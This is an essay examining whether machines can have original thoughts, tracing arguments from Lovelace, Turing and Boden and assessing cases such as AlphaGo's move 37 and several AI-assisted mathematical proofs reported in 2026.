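Original thought requires an idea that is new, has value and comes from the thinker. The last condition goes back to Ada Lovelace, who was writing about a machine that had not been built. A machine that works out the rules of a strange game meets the other proposed criterion, coping with unknown input, but it has only discovered what the game's designers already knew.

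### What Lovelace denied

In 1843 Lovelace translated an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned calculating machine that would take its instructions from punched cards. In the *Notes by the Translator* that she added, she warns readers against exaggerating the Engine's powers. It has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she writes, and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

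Lovelace's point was that people would have to supply the Engine's method, not that it couldn't produce new things. In the same notes, she suggests that it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form.

Lovelace also saw that machines differ in how much people have to supply. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, so a person had to calculate the start of each table. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for example, go up by 3, 5 and 7, and those steps go up by 2 each time. Given 1, 3 and 2, the machine could continue the table by addition. The Analytical Engine would need only the list of operations and some numbers to apply them to, so nobody would have to calculate anything beforehand.

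### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) replied to Lovelace in the paper that introduced his imitation game. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark left open whether someone could build a machine that learns. The evidence she had gave her no reason to think that the Engine could originate anything, but it didn't rule out a machine that could. Turing added that the Engine, with enough memory and speed, could imitate any other digital machine, so if any of them can originate something, a suitably programmed Engine could too.

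Turing also considered the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own mind, and replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a mental act. He thought the critics were assuming that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows all its consequences. Emil Post is a good counterexample, because he couldn't work out what his own short rule for strings of 0s and 1s would do in every case.

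But surprise alone is a very low standard. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from earlier ones. Nobody would call those replies original thoughts. In a BBC broadcast the following year, he said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if it did something *interesting* that we hadn't anticipated.

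Turing's reply about learning is more convincing. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards, punishments and instructions. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, so it would be odd to insist that the machine did only what someone knew how to order. This describes modern training well, since the developers of a neural network usually can't read the rule it has learned.

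Turing also compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a stray neutron sets off a reaction that soon dies out, but in a large enough pile the reaction keeps growing. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, one idea grows into a whole theory. If each idea leads to r more on average, the total is

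1 + r + r² + r³ + …

which is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and unlimited when r is 1 or more. Turing admitted that this comparison was not a convincing argument. It also counts ideas without judging them, and a program that prints random sentences never runs out.

### Surprise without originality

The philosopher Sylvie Delacroix objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, so Turing was answering a different claim. Surprise is neither sufficient nor necessary for originality. A rainbow can surprise us although nobody originated it, and a brilliant friend may prove an original theorem without surprising us.

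For Delacroix, originating something requires trying to challenge what other people expect while remaining intelligible to them. AlphaGo's move 37 doesn't qualify, because the program only found a legal move, and Go experts recognized that it upset their ideas about strategy. Delacroix proposes reversing Turing's question to ask whether *we* can surprise a machine in a way that makes it revise its understanding of the world.

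Programs can already register surprise in a limited sense. In information theory, the surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so an event with probability 1/8 scores 3 bits and one with probability 1/1,024 scores 10. A language model can calculate this score for every word it reads. Delacroix means something much richer than a failed prediction, and a machine that could be surprised in that way would probably understand a lot about people. That would make it a good listener, but not necessarily an original thinker. Requiring a deliberate challenge also seems too strict, since a mathematician can find an original proof while just trying to solve the problem.

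### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complain that Turing's game rewards trickery, because the people who build programs for it know that they are only trying to fool the judges. Their alternative depends on what the builders know. As Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets it out, a machine passes if

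1. it produces some output;
2. it could repeat the process, so the output isn't the result of a hardware fault;
3. its designer, or someone with the same knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the output.

Bringsjord later told Vice that engineers "know exactly what to expect" from their systems. That is roughly true of programs with hand-written rules but false of large neural networks, so these networks might seem to pass his test.

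Whether a network passes the test depends on what "explain" means. A network's developers have all its numbers and could follow the arithmetic from input to output. If that counts as an explanation, no network can pass. Riedl reports a similar criticism: anyone who could build a machine could, given enough time, explain its output, and if the machine learns, they could work out what data would lead to that output.

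If an explanation counts only when a person can understand it, neural networks pass the test too easily. A face recogniser would pass whenever it matched two photographs. A network that misclassified a photograph of a cat would also pass, because none of the three conditions requires the output to be new or good. The test would also make originality depend on the progress of research, since a network's proof would stop being original once someone worked out how the network had found it.

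*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) adds the condition that the machine must distinguish itself from its creator and claim the idea as its own. This doesn't help much, because developers can easily train a language model to claim an idea, and a poet who has forgotten writing a poem is still its author.

Riedl's own test drops the requirement about explanation. A judge asks for a type of work that meets certain conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects conditions that an average person couldn't meet. The judge adds one condition per round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across judges.

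According to Riedl, no story-writing program of 2014 could pass his test. Today's language models write the kind of story it requires in seconds. But the test is a better measure of flexibility than of originality, because the results need only be as good as an unskilled amateur's, and a machine that passes has only done what someone ordered it to do, which is all Lovelace said the Analytical Engine could do.

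### New to the thinker or new to history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody in history has had before. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* says that sleep heals us like someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, the idea is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first. Boden would give her full credit unless someone had mentioned the main parts of the idea to her in conversation.

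Herbert Gelernter's geometry program produced a proof about isosceles triangles that was new to the program, although Pappus had already found it. Historians care who had an idea first, but in judging a mind it matters more whether the idea was new to the thinker.

It is hard to establish that an idea is new to a language model, because the model was trained on so much text that almost any old idea might have been in it. An idea that is new to history can't have been in that text, so historical novelty is often the easier standard to apply, even though it seems more demanding. The idea might still be a small step from something in the training text.

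Boden also describes three ways of being creative:

- combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system;
- exploring a "conceptual space", meaning an established way of thinking such as the sonnet, tonal harmony or chess;
- transforming such a space, so that people can think what they couldn't have thought before.

She compares exploring a space to turning off the motorway onto a small road already on the map, and transforming it to moving the motorway.

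### Inside or beyond a defined set

Exploring a space often means working inside a defined set. The rules of chess determine which games are possible, so a player who finds a new idea has found something the rules already allowed. Someone who thinks that working inside a defined set takes no intelligence might therefore accept only transformation of the space as original thought.

This would exclude most of what people admire. Boden says that all professional artists and scientists explore, and defining a space may barely help anyone find what is valuable in it. Very few people can write a good sonnet, for example, even though the rules are easy to write down.

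The boundary between exploring a set of rules and transforming it is unclear. In a discussion of Boden's work in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the computer scientist Alan Bundy gives the example of rugby. A team that invents a new tactic explores what the rules allow. When the sport's governing board changes the rules, it transforms the game, but it also explores a larger space of possible rules, guided by safety and by what spectators enjoy. Boden agrees that the line isn't sharp. Musicians could count all of tonal harmony as one space, or say that composers transformed it when they began to change key within a piece.

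Whether an idea goes beyond a definition depends on which definition we choose. A poem in a completely new form still belongs to the set of all strings of letters. But a thinker can go beyond the rules they started with.

Bundy adds that a programmer usually builds the larger space for the machine and so does the hardest part. Boden replies that this is less true of evolving programs, which change their own rules at random, with the best results becoming the starting point for the next round. When the results are pictures, though, a person usually has to choose the best ones, because nobody can state clearly enough what makes a picture good.

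### Where do anyone's ideas come from?

A learning machine still gets its design and examples from people, so a follower of Lovelace can say that its ideas are those people's. Turing saw that the same argument applies to people. He asked who can be sure that their original work isn't "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". Parents and teachers had parents and teachers too, so if we keep tracing ideas back, nobody originates anything.

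In the student essay *Against Machine Originality*, Fung (2025) argues that this regress does not extend to people, because children can revise their goals and interests, whereas developers and users decide what counts as a better answer from ChatGPT. That difference is real, and choosing a good question is a valuable kind of originality. But a student can still find an original solution to a professor's problem. Children's interests also have causes, such as their genes and their friends.

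It helps to try the proposed criteria on a human discovery. Thomas Edison's team wanted a filament, the thread that glows in a light bulb, that would suit a large lighting network. The power a lamp uses is

P = I²R

where I is the current and R is the filament's resistance. With 100 times the resistance, a lamp can use the same power with a tenth of the current, and smaller currents need much less copper in the cables under the streets. The team therefore looked for a thin filament with a high resistance that wouldn't burn out. In 1879 they made one from carbonised cotton thread. They then tested thousands of plant materials, by Edison's account, and settled on bamboo.

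Edison relied heavily on others. Inventors had been making electric lamps for decades, Joseph Swan had shown one with a carbon rod in England earlier in 1879, and Edison's assistants did much of the work. No one, including Edison, would meet a criterion that required a thinker to rely on nobody else.

Edison would also do badly on the main condition of the Lovelace Test, because it is easy to explain how he found bamboo. His team tried one plant after another. Replacing cotton with bamboo also didn't transform anyone's way of thinking. If we still call the bamboo filament an original idea, then an idea can be original even when its origin is easy to explain and it doesn't transform how anyone thinks.

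Novelty and value remain conditions for original thought. The condition that the idea must come from the thinker also remains, but in a weaker form, which requires only that the thinker add something to what they received. The team did this by working out what sort of filament to look for, finding materials that nobody had thought to use, and recognising a good filament. It would be unfair to require more than this of a machine.

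### Must the thinker feel anything?

In *The mind of mechanical man*, a 1949 lecture, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he wouldn't agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same goes for other people, but we politely assume they do think. He suggested giving the machine an oral exam on its sonnet. In his imaginary example, the examiner asks why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to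 be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind being compared to it. The machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

A machine that could keep answering questions about its word choices would show that it can compare words and give sensible reasons for preferring one. That is good evidence of originality as an ability, though it doesn't prove that the same reasons guided the writing, or show whether the machine feels anything. Jefferson wanted evidence of both originality and feeling, but they are different things. Edison's bamboo filament, for example, would have worked just as well if he had been bored while developing it.

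People aren't usually conscious of how they get their ideas. Boden remarks that intuition is "the name of a question, not of an answer", because to call something intuition is only to say that someone succeeded without knowing how. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) separates the philosophical question of whether a computer could *really* be creative from scientific questions about creativity.

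Feelings matter more for a poem than for an invention like the light bulb filament. Many readers value a love poem partly because the poet was in love, and they would lose that if a machine that felt nothing wrote the same words. That is a good reason to prefer the human poem, but not to deny that the machine's lines were new or well chosen.

### Questions for judging a case

A claim that a machine has had an original thought raises four separate questions.

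Showing that an idea is new requires a search for earlier versions, which experts can miss, as W. R. Ashby did with Pappus's proof. It also helps to say exactly what is new. For example, a proof may be new when the theorem is familiar, or routine when the theorem is new.

One test of an original thought is whether it is valuable, but value is hard to judge. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not so easily whether it is important. In the arts, people disagree about what is good and change their minds from one decade to the next. Automatic scoring doesn't solve the problem. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic scores for short stories with people's ratings of 11 qualities and found almost no correlation. Language models were also unreliable judges, partly because they favoured their own output.

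*The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) quotes two standards Boden suggested for a program that makes art: people can't tell its work from a human's, or they find it just as valuable. Neither standard guarantees novelty. In the National Humanities Center discussion, Wendell Wallach recalls a talk at which Douglas Hofstadter played real pieces by composers such as Vivaldi alongside a program's imitations. The trained musicians in the audience were only slightly better than everyone else at telling them apart. The imitations were evidently good, but they copied the styles of existing composers.

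Whether a machine's idea counts as original depends partly on how much people contributed. They may have provided the problem, the method, the examples, a hint at the right moment, or the choice of which output to keep. If a program writes a thousand tunes and a composer picks the only good one, the composer has done an important part of the work. A fair account of a discovery therefore includes the failed attempts and who rejected them.

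One test of an original thought is whether search alone could have found it. Turing gives the example of looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Checking each number in turn from 51 gives the answer, 81, on the 31st try, without any insight. A result found this way can still be new and valuable, but most of the credit belongs to whoever decided what to search and how to recognise success.

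Trying every possibility works only when there are few enough of them. Boden doubts that even Edison knew clearly enough what might count as a filament to try every candidate. The possible steps in a long proof, like the moves in chess, multiply far too quickly to try them all, so a machine that finds such a proof needs some way of choosing which steps to try.

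## Have machines had original thoughts?

The strongest candidates come from the board game Go and, since May 2026, from mathematics. For each, we can ask whether the result was new, whether it mattered, how much people contributed and whether search alone could have found it.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, pressing one of Lee's stones toward the edge. Professionals rarely pressed from so far out, because doing so lets the opponent take secure territory along the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply, and he lost the game and the match.

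AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing itself. Its prediction network put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000. The program played it anyway, because its search and its estimates of who was winning favoured the move. So AlphaGo wasn't copying, although it had started from human games. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat the 2016 version 100–0.

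Go has more than 10^170 legal positions, so no program can find good moves by trying every possibility. Go programs have also influenced human players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, professionals more often played moves that nobody had tried in the same position, and these moves were better than earlier novel moves had been.

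In the fourth game Lee won with a startling move, which AlphaGo had also given about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. People readily call Lee's move original, and it's hard to see why AlphaGo's earlier move should be different, though both are ideas about only one game, Go.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose its spacing well. In a large grid, a point far from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly five grid spacings. Four lie along its row and column, and the other eight are three spacings away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². If we shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, each of those 12 is one unit away. Other spacings give more neighbours at that distance, but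 the number grows very slowly as we add points.

With the best spacing, the grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better than that in the long run. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that some arrangements give at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

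*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter, human-readable version of the proof. In its simplest example, the exponent ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so the number of points would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before ε doubled the number of pairs. Even an ε this small disproves Erdős's conjecture, which ruled out every fixed ε above zero.

The key idea came from the theory of number systems. We can treat the points of a grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians build many richer systems by adding the solutions of other equations, and some of these contain far more numbers of size 1, which give pairs of points one unit apart. According to Live in the Future, Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, explained that taking ever larger pieces of one richer system only gives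 Erdős's figure again. The model instead moved to a richer system at every step. Its reasoning notes include the suggestion that the enormous complexity of such systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

Much of the rest already existed. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to several earlier groups of mathematicians, and coding theorists had long used the same infinite sequences of number systems. The new part was applying these ideas to Erdős's problem with number systems that keep growing. Alon and colleagues also found parts of the model's argument needlessly subtle, and Sawin simplified it.

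Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, listed what a person would have needed to find the disproof before the machine did. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, think of using general number systems, and know enough about them. Some mathematician could plausibly have met each condition, but apparently nobody met them all. The disproof is a good example of what Boden calls combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.

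The result also impressed people with no commercial interest in it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, calling it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt said it was the first result an AI had produced on its own that was "exciting in itself".

It is less clear how much searching went into the proof. The model wrote it in one go, and people then used another OpenAI tool to improve the explanation. But the newsletter Natural 20 points out that OpenAI didn't disclose the prompts, the amount of computing used or the number of attempts. The proof could be the only success in a thousand attempts. Even so, a thousand attempts would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible proofs.

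### A formula that nobody expected

The Jacobian conjecture concerned when a formula that turns one point in space into another can be reversed, so that you can work out where a point started from where it ended up. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the formula stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is never zero, the formula can be reversed near any given point, because it doesn't fold or crush space there. The conjecture, open since 1939, was that if a formula uses only addition and multiplication and its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole formula can be reversed.

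Seen from above, two cars close together on a car park's spiral ramp never appear to overlap, but two cars on different floors may. The conjecture implied that nothing like this could happen with these formulas.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. It turns the point (x, y, z) into a point with these three coordinates:

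```
(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The formula's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the formula can't be reversed, because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check those three results by hand with school arithmetic. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample by computer.

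In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao wrote that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a formula. The determinant of a formula this complicated could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel, but three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each coordinate. Olivia Buzek of IBM suggested something like a brute-force search in IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, saying that "the model tried more things".

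If every coefficient is a whole number between −12 and 12, there are about 10^503 candidate formulas. Even if someone guessed that the answer was short and tried only formulas with 16 terms, the number in this one, about 3 × 10^49 would remain, far more than the number of legal chess positions. Symmetries would reduce the figure, but a program would still need a good idea of where to look.

Mathematicians soon found a reason why the formula works. We can split a cubic such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, depending on which bracket stands alone, so multiplying the parts sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if we know which bracket stood alone and change the cubic slightly, we can still follow that bracket, so we can reverse the multiplication for small changes but not overall. Surprisingly, a slice of the larger space of such pairs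 is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for that.

This explanation came afterwards, so it doesn't tell us how Fable found the formula. Fable also didn't pick the problem, which Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested to Alpöge. The result was certainly important, since Stephen Smale had included the conjecture in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for this century, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It is probably the most impressive output of any of the cases, and also the one where the machine's thinking is hardest to assess.

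### Who found the blow-up?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. If a fluid starts out moving smoothly, do the equations keep it smooth forever, or can the speed become infinite at some moment? Mathematicians call the second possibility a blow-up. A much simpler equation shows how one can happen. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. After t seconds it is

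u = 1/(1 − t)

so it reaches 2 after half a second, 10 after nine tenths, and infinity after one second.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the fluid equations can blow up in three dimensions when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize. TVP World reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent. The proof comes with a version written in Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check.

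There were earlier ideas to build on. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder in 2013 to look for a blow-up in the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction.

The dispute is about more recent work. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished results. OpenAI denies having seen them. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

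If Buckmaster is right, people pointed the agents towards the method, and the agents deserve credit for carrying it out. If OpenAI is right, the agents independently found an idea that two people were also pursuing. Checking the proof can't show which account is true, because the proof is correct either way. Deciding between them would require a full record of what the company's staff knew and what they told the agents.

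On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. They clearly had a powerful approach of their own, but they also relied heavily on AI, so this isn't simply a case of machines reusing an idea that people had.

### Proofs without a story

In 1954, the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that now underlies much of particle physics (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). One version describes gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use the quantum form of the theory all the time, but nobody had proved that it makes complete mathematical sense in four dimensions, three of space and one of time.

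OpenAI announced an AI proof of this in October 2026, which covers half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, still open in late November, is to show that the theory has a "mass gap", a smallest possible energy above that of empty space.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, who withheld it from the public while they checked it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

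Missing credit hides how much the machine added, just as a teacher can't tell which ideas in an essay without references are the student's own. It doesn't make a proof wrong, or even unoriginal, since mathematicians always build on other people's work. The first fault shows that passing a computer check is not enough, because someone still has to confirm that the machine proved what it was supposed to prove.

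In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. It dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are spread out. A smooth formula gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error below any number x is never much more than the square root of x.

Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*) reports that Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*) ran it through two independent checking programs, and neither found an error. The method is based on one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler, related problem. Alpöge steered the early work but said that "Claude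 far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks it was reasonable to suspect from earlier results that AI companies announce only the famous problems that happen to suit their machines. He thinks this doubt is not reasonable for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had so often named it in advance as the problem to watch.

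Nobody yet understands the proof as a whole. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight, and by that standard the machine hasn't proved anything yet.

Even if we accept their definition, it affects only some of these cases. Nine mathematicians have digested the unit distance proof, and Tao explained the Jacobian formula within days. People may yet understand the Riemann proof too, since a difficult new argument often takes years to understand. We know that the result is new and important, but until they understand the proof, we can't say whether it contains one brilliant idea or a vast number of routine steps.

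### Every theorem is already on a list

These results count against the claim that working within a defined set takes no original thought. Once the axioms and rules of proof are fixed, the theorems form an enumerable set, since a program could go through every possible proof in turn, as Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

The set of correct proofs is decidable, because a checker such as Lean can accept or reject each step. A mathematician looking for a proof therefore chooses from a set as well defined as the legal moves in chess.

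People credit mathematicians with original thoughts even though every proof they write is already on a list of all possible strings of symbols. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from the 1990s, was on that list too. But with 100 different symbols there are 10^200 strings only 100 symbols long, and his proof fills more than 100 pages. He needed new ideas about where to look to find it. The same reasoning must apply to machines, unless someone can point to a difference in how they search.

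### Asking the question

Defenders of the original argument can reply that finding proofs is the easier part of mathematics. Klainerman says that the creative core of mathematics lies in discovering concepts. Niels Henrik Abel proved in the 1820s that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois explained why by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's concept transformed algebra.

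Current AI systems improve at goals that people give them, and Klainerman doubts that this can lead to a new way of thinking. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he asks. (A gradient indicates which small changes would improve a learning program's score.) This is a fair challenge but not a proof, since evolution produced brains that discovered physics without having that goal either.

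Tao points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that AI tools learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries reworking into their most useful form. He expects this slow work of restating results and connecting them to related ones to be the hardest part for AI to speed up. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) adds that proof may have become so prominent only because it was the one reliable way to check intuitions on a large scale.

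Buzzard thinks machines are "abysmal" at asking questions. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that their questions are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". He also noted that the great problems are named after the people who posed them rather than those who solved them. His assessment, from July 2026, is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that month, predicted that within a few years AI would also propose new conjectures and insightful definitions.

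Some much older programs did produce reasonable questions. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's AM started with simple ideas about sets and a few hundred rules about what makes an idea interesting. It reached the concepts of numbers and then primes, but soon stopped producing good ideas. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti generated conjectures about networks of points joined by lines. One was that the average distance between two points is never greater than the size of the largest group of points with no line between any two of them. This conjecture is neither obvious nor boring, and Fan Chung published a proof in 1988.

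Lenat and Fajtlowicz wrote the rules their programs used to judge what was interesting, and people picked out the conjectures worth proving. So these programs show that a machine can pose a good question, but not that it can recognise one without help.

### Research ideas, before and after the work

A few experiments have tested machines on choosing what to study. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared proposals by 49 researchers with proposals by a language model, all about how to improve language models. They rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it, and 79 experts scored the proposals blind.

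| Score out of 10 | Researchers' ideas | Model's ideas | Model's ideas, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The experts found the model's ideas more novel than the researchers' ideas. The researchers may not have offered their best ideas, since most came up with one on the spot for the study. The bigger problem is that an idea can sound new and exciting without leading to useful results.

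The same three researchers tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 experts one of the ideas to carry out. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts scored blind. Scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including on novelty, and the model's lead disappeared. Once the experiments were done, reviewers could see weaknesses that had not been apparent in the proposals.

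In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals, on the assumption that some might be copied. The experts judged that 24% closely paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work. Ordinary reviewers can easily miss such borrowing, because they aren't looking for it and can't have read everything.

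All three studies used models that are now about two years old, so they are weak evidence of what today's models can do. They are more useful for deciding how to test new models. A panel's first impression that an idea is novel is worth little until someone has searched for earlier versions of the idea and carried it out.

### Many models, one metaphor

Si and his colleagues also found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model produced on each topic were distinct.

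Different models also repeat each other. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver. The models come from competing companies, but they learned from much the same text, and developers then trained them towards answers that most people like.

People who use language models for ideas can end up writing more alike. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), almost 300 people wrote very short stories, some with the option of seeing ideas from a language model. Readers rated stories by writers who could see five such ideas as about 8% more novel than stories by writers with no help, but the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

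Sameness makes an idea less likely to be new to history, because thousands of other users may have received it already, but it doesn't prove that a particular idea is unoriginal. A good idea is no worse because a model has it 50 times. Sameness also matters for the harder test, since new questions tend to come from people who look where others don't. The unit distance proof shows that a model can do this at least sometimes, because the proof went against what most experts believed.

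### Physics up to 1911

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more demanding test, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). A system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

The date is well chosen, because most of the ingredients of general relativity existed by then. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by 43 seconds of arc per century (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough region. But nobody had combined these into a theory in which matter curves space and time.

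A physicist could also check the machine's answer. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory, general relativity, gives about twice as much because it includes the curvature of space. A machine that had only rephrased the physics of 1911 would get the smaller figure.

In principle, the test limits how much people could have supplied, because the system couldn't have read the theory anywhere. In practice, later knowledge is hard to keep out. A scan of an old book may include a modern preface, and a physicist who knows the answer may give unintended hints just by asking about Mercury rather than a puzzle that led nowhere.

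There is also much less text to learn from. Researchers at the University of Zurich built a family of language models called Ranke-4B and trained the earliest version only on texts up to 1913. That version learned from 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest modern models learn from trillions. The project is meant for studying history rather than discovering physics, and no model of this kind is known to have derived general relativity.

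A machine that passed would have met Klainerman's challenge almost exactly as it was worded, and it would be very hard to deny that the machine had had an original thought. We would learn much less from a failure, because thousands of physicists had the same information in 1911, and all but a handful of them would have failed too.
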